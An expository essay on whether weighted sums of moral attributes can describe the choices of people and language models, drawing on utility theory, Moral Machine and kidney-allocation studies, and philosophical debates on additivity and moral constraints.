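Many moral choices have uncertain outcomes. A drug may relieve a patient or kill them, and a model that advises on it has to weigh the probabilities. The standard textbook on such choices between options with several attributes is by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa (1976). *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (Keeney, 1976) summarises the main results. These results use a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

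The additive form now needs a stronger condition, additive independence. A chooser who satisfies it considers only the chances for each attribute separately, not how the attributes are combined. Consider two clinic policies. Under the all-or-nothing policy, a patient has a 50% chance of both getting pain relief and being treated in turn, and a 50% chance of neither. Under the one-or-the-other policy, the patient always gets exactly one of the two, with a 50% chance of each. Both policies offer a 50% chance of pain relief and a 50% chance of being treated in turn, so a chooser who satisfies additive independence must be indifferent between them.

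With utilities of 0.6 for relief alone, 0.4 for fair treatment alone, 1 for both and 0 for neither, the averages are:

All or nothing: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

One or the other: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

Someone might reasonably disagree with that indifference, because a patient who gets neither relief nor fair treatment has been failed completely. A model might make large trade-offs to avoid that outcome.

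Mutual utility independence leaves room for such a view. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the rest. Keeney's example is a choice between losing half the fish in a stream for certain and an even chance of losing all or none. Keeney thinks most people would take the certain loss. If fish are utility independent of electricity, someone who takes the certain loss when electricity is cheap will also take it when electricity is expensive. When two attributes are each utility independent of the other, the utility function has to be additive or multiplicative. For two attributes, the multiplicative form is

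u = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k·k1·k2·u1·u2

where u1 and u2 run from 0 to 1, k1 is the utility of having only the first attribute at its best, k2 is the same for the second, and k is whatever number makes the utility of having both equal to 1.

Suppose relief alone is worth 0.5 and fair treatment alone 0.3. The two together must be worth 1, so the last term contributes 0.2 and k is 0.2 / 0.15, or about 1.33. The all-or-nothing policy averages 0.5 and the one-or-the-other policy averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the model prefers to gamble on getting both. If relief alone is worth 0.7 and fair treatment alone 0.6, the last term is −0.3 and k is about −0.71. The one-or-the-other policy then averages 0.65, while the all-or-nothing policy still averages 0.5, so the model prefers the policy that is certain to avoid complete failure.

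For three or more attributes, the multiplicative form is 1 + k·u = (1 + k·k1·u1)(1 + k·k2·u2)...(1 + k·kn·un). Keeney assumes only that one attribute is utility independent of all the others and that each pair including it is preferentially independent of the rest. Six attributes therefore require six assumptions, each about a single attribute or a trade-off between two. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* argues that people can realistically check such assumptions, and describes a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

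A model's preferences can be additive when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. For the model with 0.5 and 0.3, for example, taking the logarithm of 1 + k·u turns the formula into a sum, in which relief accounts for about 60% of the total and fair treatment for 40%. This model makes the same choices between certain outcomes as the additive model with 0.6 and 0.4, but the two disagree about the clinic policies. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* derives all the utility functions that are compatible with an additive ranking of certain outcomes. An auditor who has tested a weight vector only on certain outcomes therefore has little basis for using it to predict a model's choices between gambles.

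The multiplicative form can also produce reversals like the one with loyalty if the scales have no limits. Raising u2 makes the outcome worse when u1 falls so far that 1 + k·k1·u1 is negative. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, proved that among the additive, multiplicative and quasi-additive forms, only the additive form avoids reversals if utility has no upper or lower limit. This problem doesn't arise on scales from 0 to 1.

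### How many numbers a formula needs

Keeney points out that the multiplicative form needs no more information than the additive one, because both require a scale and a constant for each attribute, and those constants determine k. But the multiplicative form uses a single k for every interaction. If k is positive, all attributes reinforce one another, and if it is negative, they all partly substitute for one another. The form therefore can't represent a model for which care and fairness reinforce each other while loyalty and authority are substitutes.

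The multilinear form gives a separate constant to every attribute and every combination of attributes. It applies whenever each attribute is utility independent of the rest. For three attributes it has seven terms: three for single attributes, three for pairs and one for all three together. For n attributes it has 2^n − 1 terms. A common compromise keeps only the terms for single attributes and pairs.

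| Attributes | Additive | With all pairs | Full multilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 (moral foundations with liberty) | 6 | 21 | 63 |
| 10 (Schwartz's basic values) | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 19 (refined Schwartz values) | 19 | 190 | 524,287 |

At 15 or 20 observations per number, a model with six attributes requires about 100 observations in the additive form, 315 to 420 with all pairs, and 945 to 1,260 in the full multilinear form. A language model can answer thousands of questions in an hour, so all three are feasible. With nineteen values, pairs are still feasible but the full form isn't. The table also assumes that the scale for each attribute is already known. If the auditor has to estimate how bad each of five levels of harm is, the care attribute alone needs four numbers instead of one.

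The bigger problem with interaction terms is that they make the weights harder to interpret. One pairwise term is enough to represent the loyalty reversal. If the auditor scores a fair cause 1 and an unjust one 0, the formula −1 × loyalty + 2 × loyalty × cause makes loyalty add 1 in a fair cause and subtract 1 in an unjust one. The weight on loyalty is then −1, which would make the model look opposed to loyalty. If the auditor instead scores an unjust cause 1 and a fair one 0, the same choices give a loyalty weight of +1 and an interaction weight of −2. In a formula with interactions, the weight on a single attribute describes its effect only when the attributes it interacts with are at zero, so the weight depends on where the auditor sets zero.

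### Why a weight needs a range

The theorem for outcomes that are certain produces the curves v1, v2 and so on, which convert levels into value, but it doesn't produce weights. An auditor creates a weight by picking a worst and a best level for an attribute and scoring them 0 and 1. The weight is the difference in value between those two levels on the original curve, so it changes if the auditor picks different ones.

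Suppose that, in a model's choices, hurting someone's feelings counts as 1 unit of badness, breaking their arm as 20, killing them as 1,000, and breaking a rule as 10. The auditor scores each option on care, from 1 for no harm down to 0 for the worst harm in the test, and on authority, with 1 for keeping the rule and 0 for breaking it. The auditor also makes the weights add up to 1.

| Worst harm in the test | Weight on care | Weight on authority |
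|---|---|---|
| Hurt feelings | 1/11 = 0.09 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Broken arm | 20/30 = 0.67 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Death | 1,000/1,010 = 0.99 | 10/1,010 = 0.01 |

Every row describes the same model, although the first seems to show a rigid rule-follower and the last a model that gives rules little weight. The model would break the rule to prevent a broken arm or a death, but not to spare someone's feelings. The scores change to compensate for the weights. On the scale that ends in death, breaking someone's arm scores 0.98 for care, only slightly worse than no harm.

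This is why Bouyssou and Pirlot say that it makes no sense to ask whether one attribute is "more important" than another. It does make sense to ask whether a model rates a broken arm as worse than a broken rule. The same caution applies to moral foundations. If a set of stories has assaults under care and minor snubs under loyalty, a model may appear to rank care higher because the assaults are more serious than the snubs.

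People who give weights directly tend to overlook the range of each attribute. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments on three ways of asking for weights. When people rated how important each attribute was, their weights did not respond to the range at all. The other two methods were trade-off judgments, in which people balance a gain on one attribute against a loss on another, and swing weights, in which they compare the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best. Both sets of weights grew with the range, but by less than they should have. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted too little.

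These experiments were on people, and a language model might respond differently. But an auditor who asks a model to rate the importance of care from 1 to 10 is using the method that did worst, and the answer has no definite meaning because the question doesn't specify a range. It is safer to infer the weight from choices and publish it with the range it applies to, for example "from no injury to a broken arm".

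### Why fitted weights mix priorities with noise

Even with the ranges fixed, the weights that an auditor fits to choices depend on how consistently the model chooses. Let s stand for the amount of noise in the model's choices. The probability of choosing a over b is then

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−((V(a) − V(b)) / s))

Doubling every weight and doubling s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of choices can reveal the weights and the noise separately. Logistic regression estimates each weight divided by s. Here are fitted coefficients for three imaginary models:

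| | Care | Fairness | Authority | Care ÷ authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Model C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

B has the same priorities as A but is less decisive, while C has different priorities. If one option is a point better on care and the other is a point better on authority, A picks the care option 73% of the time, B 62%, and C 38%. The care column alone doesn't show this difference between B and C, because both have half of A's weight on care.

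People can differ in this way because some people's choices depend more heavily on things outside the formula, which makes their coefficients on everything inside it smaller (Hess and Train, 2017). For a language model, those things could include the order of the options or the wording of the question, so a model that is easily swayed by wording will seem to care less about every moral attribute on the list. According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in consumers' weights is of this kind, with all of a person's weights scaled up or down together.

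The sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, has a similar effect. If the model answers with a single word, A or B, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of its choice and so doubles every coefficient. Two auditors who test the same model at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 could publish care weights of 1.5 and 3. At a temperature of zero, the model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question. If a weighted sum fits those answers perfectly, the regression has no finite solution.

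Dividing one coefficient by another removes s. In the last column of the table, a point of care is worth 1.5 points of authority for A and B, and 0.75 points for C. Ratios are therefore better than raw coefficients for comparing models, though they become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. They also discard decisiveness, which an auditor may want to report separately.

If all of one language model's coefficients are larger than another's, it is risky to infer that the first model is less noisy. Hess and Train show that if a statistical model assumes coefficients rise and fall together only because of noise, its estimate of the noise will also include the effect of anything else that makes them do so. For example, one language model might give all the listed moral values more weight than another does, relative to something off the list such as cost or the user's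 convenience. The analysis would then treat a real difference in values as a difference in noise.

### Choosing the attributes

All these results assume a given list of attributes, and a poor list can make additive preferences look non-additive. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention a diner who prefers pizza to steak but would rather have one of each over two days than pizza twice. If the attributes are today's meal and tomorrow's meal, independence fails, because what the diner wants tomorrow depends on what they eat today. If variety is added as a third attribute, a sum can represent the same preferences. Many authors, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot, think that failures of independence almost always come from badly chosen attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot themselves stress that it is easy to find cases where independence is the wrong assumption, such as diners who want red wine with beef and white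 wine with fish.

The loyalty reversal might have a similar explanation. Perhaps the model penalizes the harm that loyal people do to outsiders when their cause is unjust, not the loyalty itself. If loyalty has a weight of 1 and harm to outsiders has a weight of −3, a loyal act in a fair cause scores 1, a loyal act that helps an unjust cause hurt outsiders scores 1 − 3 = −2, and a disloyal act that hurts nobody scores 0. The weighted sum then ranks loyalty above disloyalty in the fair cause and below it in the unjust one, with the same positive weight on loyalty in both.

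Adding harm to outsiders to the list lets the auditor predict new cases, whereas adding an attribute defined as "loyal in an unjust cause" would only restate the exception. Suppose a soldier in an unjust war sits through the night with a dying comrade, which is loyal and harms nobody. If harm to outsiders explains why loyalty counted against people in unjust causes, the model should count loyalty in this soldier's favour. If the model still counts it against the soldier, the new attribute hasn't made the preferences fit a weighted sum, and the auditor needs either an interaction term or another list. Mathematics can't supply that list or establish whether moral reasons should be added up at all.

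## Do people weigh moral considerations by adding them up?

Language models learn from human writing, and developers often train them further on human ratings of their answers. If a weighted sum fits people's moral choices, it might also fit the choices of a model that imitates people. A weighted sum predicts people's choices well on average, but very poorly in certain kinds of cases.

### Fifteen million choices

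Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested weighted sums on 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should hit. They used only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

Their additive model had 22 weights. Twenty were for the kinds of character in the game, such as a girl, a male doctor, a criminal or a dog. The other two were penalties, one for a group the car could spare only by swerving and one for a group crossing illegally. The model added the weights for each group and used the logistic function to turn the difference between the totals into a probability.

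For comparison, the team trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. The network could combine the facts in any way, and could even treat a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right. Its accuracy therefore gives a rough idea of how well people's judgments could be predicted from that information. The team fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

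| Model | Accuracy | Gain over chance, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| The two penalties only | 63.0% | 49% |
| The twenty characters only | 71.9% | 82% |
| Characters and penalties | 75.6% | 96% |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the network beats chance by 26.8 percentage points and the full additive model beats it by 25.6, which is 96% of the network's improvement. The additive model did better than the network on small samples, and the network did better only when it had a lot of data.

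Neither could get close to 100%, because players disagreed with one another. Even a table listing the majority's answer to every dilemma would predict only 80.4% of choices correctly, and that figure is slightly too high because the table was tested on the same choices used to build it.

### What the sum got wrong

The additive model's predictions differed most from the network's in dilemmas where the car will hit a human crossing illegally unless it swerves and hits an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the additive model predicted that 70% of players would let the car hit the human. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%.

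The team also fitted a variant of the model, and its weights show how this happens. A man has a weight of 0.69 and a dog 0.15. But the model subtracts 0.95 from the man's score because he is crossing illegally and 0.27 because the car would have to swerve to spare him, which leaves him at −0.53. That is 0.68 below the dog, so the logistic formula puts the chance that the car hits him at 66%. Most players evidently didn't reason like this, since they saved the human whatever the traffic light showed.

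Errors this large can produce only a small average gap if they are rare. When 70% of people choose one way and a model predicts the other, the model is right 30% of the time instead of 70%. If just 3% of the choices were like this, they would account for the whole 1.2-point difference between the additive model and the network.

Agrawal and colleagues found these errors by comparing the additive model with the network instead of with the raw data. The biggest mismatch with the raw data was a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players apparently ran over four people to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of players chose the animals, so the 99.4% is almost certainly noise. The network predicted 17%, which is within the range for the similar dilemmas.

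The team then improved the additive model by hand. Adding a preference for humans over animals, another for the young over the old, and four more comparisons that the game's designers had built in raised accuracy to 76.0%. Later rounds added comparisons such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of conditions, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals. The model reached the network's 76.8% only after the last round, when it had about 210 weights instead of 22.

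The longer list is also harder to interpret. In the final model a man has a weight of 0.34 and a dog 0.33, because the separate preference for humans over animals now accounts for most of the difference between them. Someone who read only the character weights would conclude that people value dogs about as much as men, and more than old men (0.27).

An automatic search didn't find these repairs. It started from the original features and all their two-way and three-way combinations, and its accuracy never rose above 75.9%. "Humans against animals" depends on all twenty characters at once, so no combination of two or three features can express it.

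### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

A search through 15 million choices can turn up flukes, so Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people for three preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting the data.

The preference for humans over animals had an exception for criminals. The model kept overestimating how often players would save a criminal instead of an animal from being hit. In the experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving one of four men, who was either a criminal, homeless, old or ordinary. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the others. A low weight on criminals would also produce this result. The argument for an exception is that the model already gave criminals their own low weight and still needed a separate term for choices between criminals and animals.

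The experiment on children comes closer to a direct test of adding. It compares a choice between a girl and an old woman with the same choice after another woman is added to each side. In the original additive model, the two added women cancel out, so players' choices should not change. In the Moral Machine data, they changed very little if the girl was crossing legally. But if she was crossing illegally and the car was heading for her, 66% of players saved her when she was alone and only 53% when she was with the added woman. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for jaywalking but not an adult.

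Differences between players can't explain this result, because the extra women would cancel out for any player who added up the considerations, whatever their weights. An auditor could still fit the result with a sum by adding an attribute for this exception, such as "adults who are breaking the law".

The new experiment found a significant difference in three of the four cases where the team had predicted one, and no significant difference in seven of the eight where they had predicted none. The team presents this as a confirmation, but the differences in the supplementary table run in the opposite direction from those in the game. For example, when the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, people saved him 64% of the time when he was alone and 71% when he was with an adult. The column headings may be swapped. If they aren't, the extra adult affected people's choices in the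 opposite direction from the one predicted.

The last experiment used crossings with no signal, where nobody can tell who is breaking the law. If the car was heading for a woman and could hit a man instead, players treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal. If it was heading for the man, they saved him 14% of the time, well below the halfway point of 25%. The same happened with athletes and large people. Players gave the benefit of the doubt to the characters they already favoured, so the effect of the signal depended on who was in front of the car. All eight of the team's predictions held.

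### Who should get the kidney?

The Moral Machine models fit one set of weights to millions of people, so they don't show how any one person decides. Studies of kidney allocation look at individuals. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to choose between pairs of patients and explain their reasons. The patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. Participants described several rules, some of which a weighted sum can reproduce:

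| What some participants did | Can a weighted sum reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Treated two dependents the same as one | Yes, if the scale jumps from 0 to 1 at the first dependent and then stays flat |
| Gave each patient a point for every feature on which that patient was ahead | Always if each feature has only two levels, but not in general |
| Went by the most important feature, and looked at the next if the patients were close | Not in general |
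| Counted child dependents only if the children or the patient were young | Only with an interaction or a new attribute, such as "young dependents" |
| Gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar | No, because a patient's score would depend on who the other patient was |

Keswani and colleagues treat thresholds as evidence against additivity. In the sense of additivity used in decision theory, though, a threshold only changes the shape of one scale. The rule about close patients is a more serious problem. One participant put years of life first and turned to dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years, and take three patients:

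| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close in years of life, as are B and C, so B beats A and C beats B on dependents. But A and C are eight years apart, so A beats C on years of life. These preferences form a cycle, so no way of scoring the options can reproduce them.

The interviews also provide evidence for adding. Participants saw five descriptions of how someone might decide, including going with one's gut and following if-then rules. Many said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the results was closest to what they did. But they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much, and some seemed to be describing the policy they would recommend instead of their own reasoning. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered.

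*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds such rules into a statistical model. The model first converts each feature into a score, using a curve learned from one person's choices. The curve can have a threshold, flatten out or ignore the feature, and its shape can depend on one other feature. The model then adds up the scores and compares the patients. If no curve depends on another feature, the result is an additive model with flexible scales. If every curve is also a straight line, it is ordinary logistic regression.

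The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, and to five simulated people whom they had programmed with rules from the interviews. These are the average accuracies on choices that the models hadn't seen:

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
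| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the rules improved accuracy by at most one point. They helped more with the simulated people, but there the researchers didn't let any curve depend on another feature, so all of the improvement came from letting the scales curve. This is evidence against straight-line scales, but not against adding.

Two models can predict a person's choices equally well but give different accounts of how that person decides. For one participant in Study One, the rule-based model was right 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. According to the rule-based model, this person cared about years of life only when a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression can't represent that condition because it has to give years of life the same weight for every patient. As with the random weights that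 Dawes tested, accurate predictions don't show that a formula has captured someone's priorities.

### Coherent trade-offs

Other research suggests that people weigh moral values in an orderly way. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato et al., 2022) uses a dilemma that allows compromise, unlike the standard trolley problem. A country that is certain to win a war can end it sooner by bombing civilians. In one version, six million soldiers will die if it doesn't bomb. If it kills four million civilians, almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose a point in between, where each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers.

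The team gave 1,745 people 21 versions with different numbers. Each person answered all 21 twice, once for a war that the civilians had opposed and the soldiers were forced to fight, and once for a war that either the civilians supported or the soldiers had volunteered to fight. 71% of people chose some compromises in at least one of the two rounds.

The researchers then checked the answers against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard test of rational choice that rules out circular preferences. If someone's choices imply, directly or through a chain of other choices, that one outcome is better than another, none of their other choices may imply the opposite. Depending on how the war was described, 71% to 78% of people never violated the axiom, whereas simulated people who answered at random typically violated it 61 times. Someone who always picks the same extreme can't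 violate it, which raises the overall figures, but even among people who compromised, 58% to 64% had no violations.

These results are good evidence that many people consult something like a score. The team estimated its form from people's average answers. With one parameter rounded slightly, the formula is

V = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight on civilians. This is a sum, but the square roots matter. If value rose in a straight line with the number of lives, the best answer would always be an extreme (except for exact ties). Someone who thought one civilian worth more than 1.5 soldiers would spare every civilian, and someone who thought the opposite would spare none. With square roots, the first lives saved in each group add the most value, so the best answer is a compromise.

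The weight on civilians also changed with the story. The last two columns below show what the formula recommends for the version with four million civilians and six million soldiers:

| Description of the war | α | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported it, soldiers conscripted | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Civilians opposed it, soldiers conscripted | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
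| Civilians opposed it, soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people construct a temporary scoring function for each situation. On that view, there is no single weight for civilian lives for an auditor to find.

A fixed vector might still fit the results if it gave separate weights to willing and unwilling people. The study can't test this, because its three descriptions are just enough to work out the relative weights of the four kinds of life. A fourth description, in which both the civilians and the soldiers were willing, could test it. The weights imply an α of about 0.71 for that case, and a clearly different result would mean that willingness doesn't simply rescale the value of each group's lives.

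### Order without a sum

Transitivity is a more basic requirement than additivity. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether 28 people's moral preferences were transitive. People give different answers to the same question at different times, so preferences that appear circular may be only noise. The researchers therefore compared several accounts of the noise. In one, a person has a fixed ranking and sometimes departs from it. In another, the ranking itself varies but is transitive at every moment.

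All 28 people's answers were consistent with both accounts. A stricter version of the fixed ranking, which allowed only a little noise, did poorly, and the statistical comparison favoured rankings that vary. This result is in tension with the kidney interviews, because anyone who strictly followed the rule about close patients would sometimes make circular choices. Perhaps people apply such rules more loosely than they describe them, or the moral options in this test may have lacked the small, graded differences that would reveal them.

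Neither transitivity nor the coherence that Guzmán and colleagues found implies that people add up moral considerations. Anyone who scores each option and picks the highest will choose transitively, whatever formula they use. The earlier formula, care × authority + fairness, is one example, and it produces choices that no weighted sum can match. The war dilemma can't reveal such a pattern because it involves only two quantities, with no third that could change how much of one people would give up for the other.

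People's moral priorities can also depend on how the researcher asks. *Moral Preference Reversals* reports that people who saw one case at a time rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. The order reversed when people saw both cases side by side. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* found similar reversals and suggests that numbers count for more when people can compare them directly, while qualitative features count for more in separate ratings. Weights fitted to ratings may therefore differ from weights fitted to comparisons, even if both fit their own data well.

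### From people to models trained on them

The network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on human moral choices had no built-in rule that humans come before animals, yet it predicted that players would save the jaywalking human. When the team added the hand-made comparisons as inputs, its accuracy improved on small datasets but hardly changed on large ones, which suggests that with enough data it had already learned them. A model that learns to imitate people closely can therefore learn the exceptions they make as well as their weights, so an auditor shouldn't expect its choices to be exactly additive.

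Much of a language model's training text, however, consists of people arguing about and justifying decisions, and the kidney interviews suggest that such accounts only partly match how people choose. The text also comes from many people. If half of them counted years of life only for patients with dependents, and the other half only for patients without, then on average years of life would matter about equally for both kinds of patient. A simple sum could then describe the choices of a model that learned this average, even though it would not describe those of any person the model learned from.

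Developers commonly fit a scoring model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Cousins and colleagues note that such methods assume a form for people's preferences without checking that it matches how people decide. If every answer gets a single score, the resulting ranking is transitive even when people's comparisons are not. But the score can combine moral considerations in any way, so using a single score doesn't make the language model add them up.

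Human data therefore can't show whether a particular language model adds up moral considerations, but they do suggest a test. An auditor could give the model the dilemma about the jaywalking girl, then add a woman to each side and see whether its answer changes.

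## Should moral considerations be added up?

Moral philosophers often measure a moral factor much as an auditor would, by describing two cases that differ only in that factor and asking whether one is worse. In 1975 James Rachels used this method to compare killing with letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to inherit a fortune. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels judged that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

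Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to the method. Rachels' argument has these steps:

1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

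Kagan rejects step 3. He thinks people find it plausible because they assume that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its factors. In a weighted sum, killing adds some amount w to an act's badness, and everything the two cases share cancels out. The difference in badness between the cases is then w in every such pair, so if it is zero in the bathroom pair, it is zero in every other pair too.

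This also requires w to stay the same across situations. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* calls reasons separable if the weight of each doesn't depend on which other reasons are present. Someone could add up reasons and still think that killing weighs more in some situations than in others. The bathroom cases would then show its weight only in similar situations.

### Two pairs, two answers

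Kagan points out that a different pair of cases can give the opposite answer. Woollard illustrates this in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* with a mountain rescue worker driving two injured people to hospital. In one case, a boulder is rolling towards a third person, Charlie, and the worker drives on because stopping to save him would mean that the two passengers die. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the worker pushes it onto Charlie because that is the only way through. Driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not, although the outcomes are the same. If the method were sound, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

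Kagan also asks why moral factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. For example, the badness of an act might be the harm minus any excuse for it, with the excuse multiplied by 1 for someone who lets the harm happen and by 0 for someone who does it. Smith and Jones have no excuse, so their acts are equally bad. The rescue worker has a good excuse, but it counts only when he drives on and lets the harm happen.

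A sum can get closer to these judgments than Kagan's argument suggests, however. Suppose an act is permissible only if the lives saved, minus the lives lost, minus 1.5 for killing, come to more than zero:

| Act | Lives saved | Lives lost | Penalty for killing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith drowns the child | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Jones lets him drown | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The worker pushes the boulder | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
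| The worker drives on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula correctly implies that only driving on is permissible. Its only possible mistake is rating Smith as worse than Jones. So the two pairs are evidence against adding up moral considerations only if Smith and Jones are equally bad.

Several philosophers doubt that this is what the bathroom cases show. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's point that two wines may differ even if nobody can taste the difference once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. The men's willingness to kill a child for money could likewise hide a smaller difference between the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm proposed a more sensitive test. She thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn argued that doing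 harm is harder to justify than allowing it, which doesn't imply that unjustified killings are worse than unjustified failures to save. Similarly, the police need less justification than other people to enter someone's home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad.

Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, concludes from the conflict between such pairs that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. That follows only if killing makes a difference in every case or in none, which Kagan denies. Kagan's argument shows that one pair of cases can't establish a factor's weight, but not that the factor has no fixed weight. To show that, a critic needs cases in which the factor's effect clearly changes.

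### Reasons that change direction

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes two views of moral reasons, atomism and holism (Donnan 2008). Atomists think that a feature which favours an act in one case must favour it in every case where it occurs. Holists, including Dancy, think that the same feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third.

Dancy and others have names for the ways context can affect a reason. The examples about jokes below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), and the one about pleasure comes from Levine's *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*.

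| Role of the context | Example | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater | A remark is funny, but offensive, so its humour is no reason to make it | Falls to zero |
| Enabler | Humour is a reason only if the audience will appreciate it | Zero until the condition holds |
| Intensifier | Humour counts for more when the mood is too sombre | Rises |
| Reversal | Pleasure is usually good, but pleasure at someone's pain makes things worse | Changes sign |

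Defeat is different from being outweighed. Making the joke funnier might make it worth telling if the offence only outweighed the humour, but it doesn't help if the offence defeats the humour. Derek Parfit's view of inequality has a similar structure. According to Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Parfit holds that inequality is a bad feature but doesn't make an outcome worse when it arises only because extra people exist.

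Holism claims only that a feature's moral force can vary with context. Some features might still have the same force in every actual case, so a particular weight vector could work even if holism is true. Holists also disagree about how much depends on context. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends the moderate view that some considerations vary in direction while others always count the same way. Some philosophers sympathetic to Dancy accept that the justice of an act always counts in its favour, though Dancy doubts even this. If the moderate view is right, a fixed weight might make sense for fairness but not for loyalty or authority.

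Like Dancy, Kamm holds that a property can behave differently in different contexts, which she calls the Principle of Contextual Interaction. Unlike him, she looks for principles that explain when this happens. Two famous cases show how hard that is. In Philippa Foot's case, a judge can stop a riot that will kill five innocent people by framing one innocent man and having him executed. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's case, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Many people think the bystander may act but the judge may not.

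The bystander and the judge would each save five people by killing one, a net gain of four lives. To permit the bystander's choice and forbid the judge's, the penalty for killing would have to be less than four lives for the bystander and more than four for the judge. The bystander's penalty can't be zero either, because, as Kamm notes, it would be wrong to turn the trolley away from five people and onto another five. So either the weight of killing depends on the context, or the list of attributes is missing one, such as whether someone's death is the means of saving the others. Philosophers have been looking for that attribute for more than half a century, and Thomson decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all.

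### Constraints and refusals to trade

Some people think that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. A judge with an absolute constraint against killing the innocent wouldn't frame an innocent man for a capital crime to save five people or five million. No finite weight can represent this constraint if the stakes have no limit. If killing has a penalty of a thousand lives, the total is positive whenever the net gain is more than a thousand lives, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold.

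A test with limited stakes can't distinguish an absolute rule against killing from a large penalty for it. If no case in the test involves more than 100 lives, a penalty of 101 lives fits both a judge who would never kill and one who would kill one person to save a thousand but not a hundred. This is another reason to publish a weight with the range of stakes it applies to.

Not all constraints are absolute. Quinn thought that people's bodies don't really belong to them if others may destroy those bodies whenever the total benefit exceeds the loss. A right against this can be very strong without being unlimited, and a large finite weight could represent it.

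Even then, the weight has to be on the right attribute. If the attribute is "innocent deaths", any weight on avoiding them favours framing the man, because one death is fewer than five. Similarly, a model with a huge weight on preventing killings might be willing to kill to prevent other killings. The constraint concerns what the judge does, so the attribute has to be something like "innocent deaths that the chooser causes".

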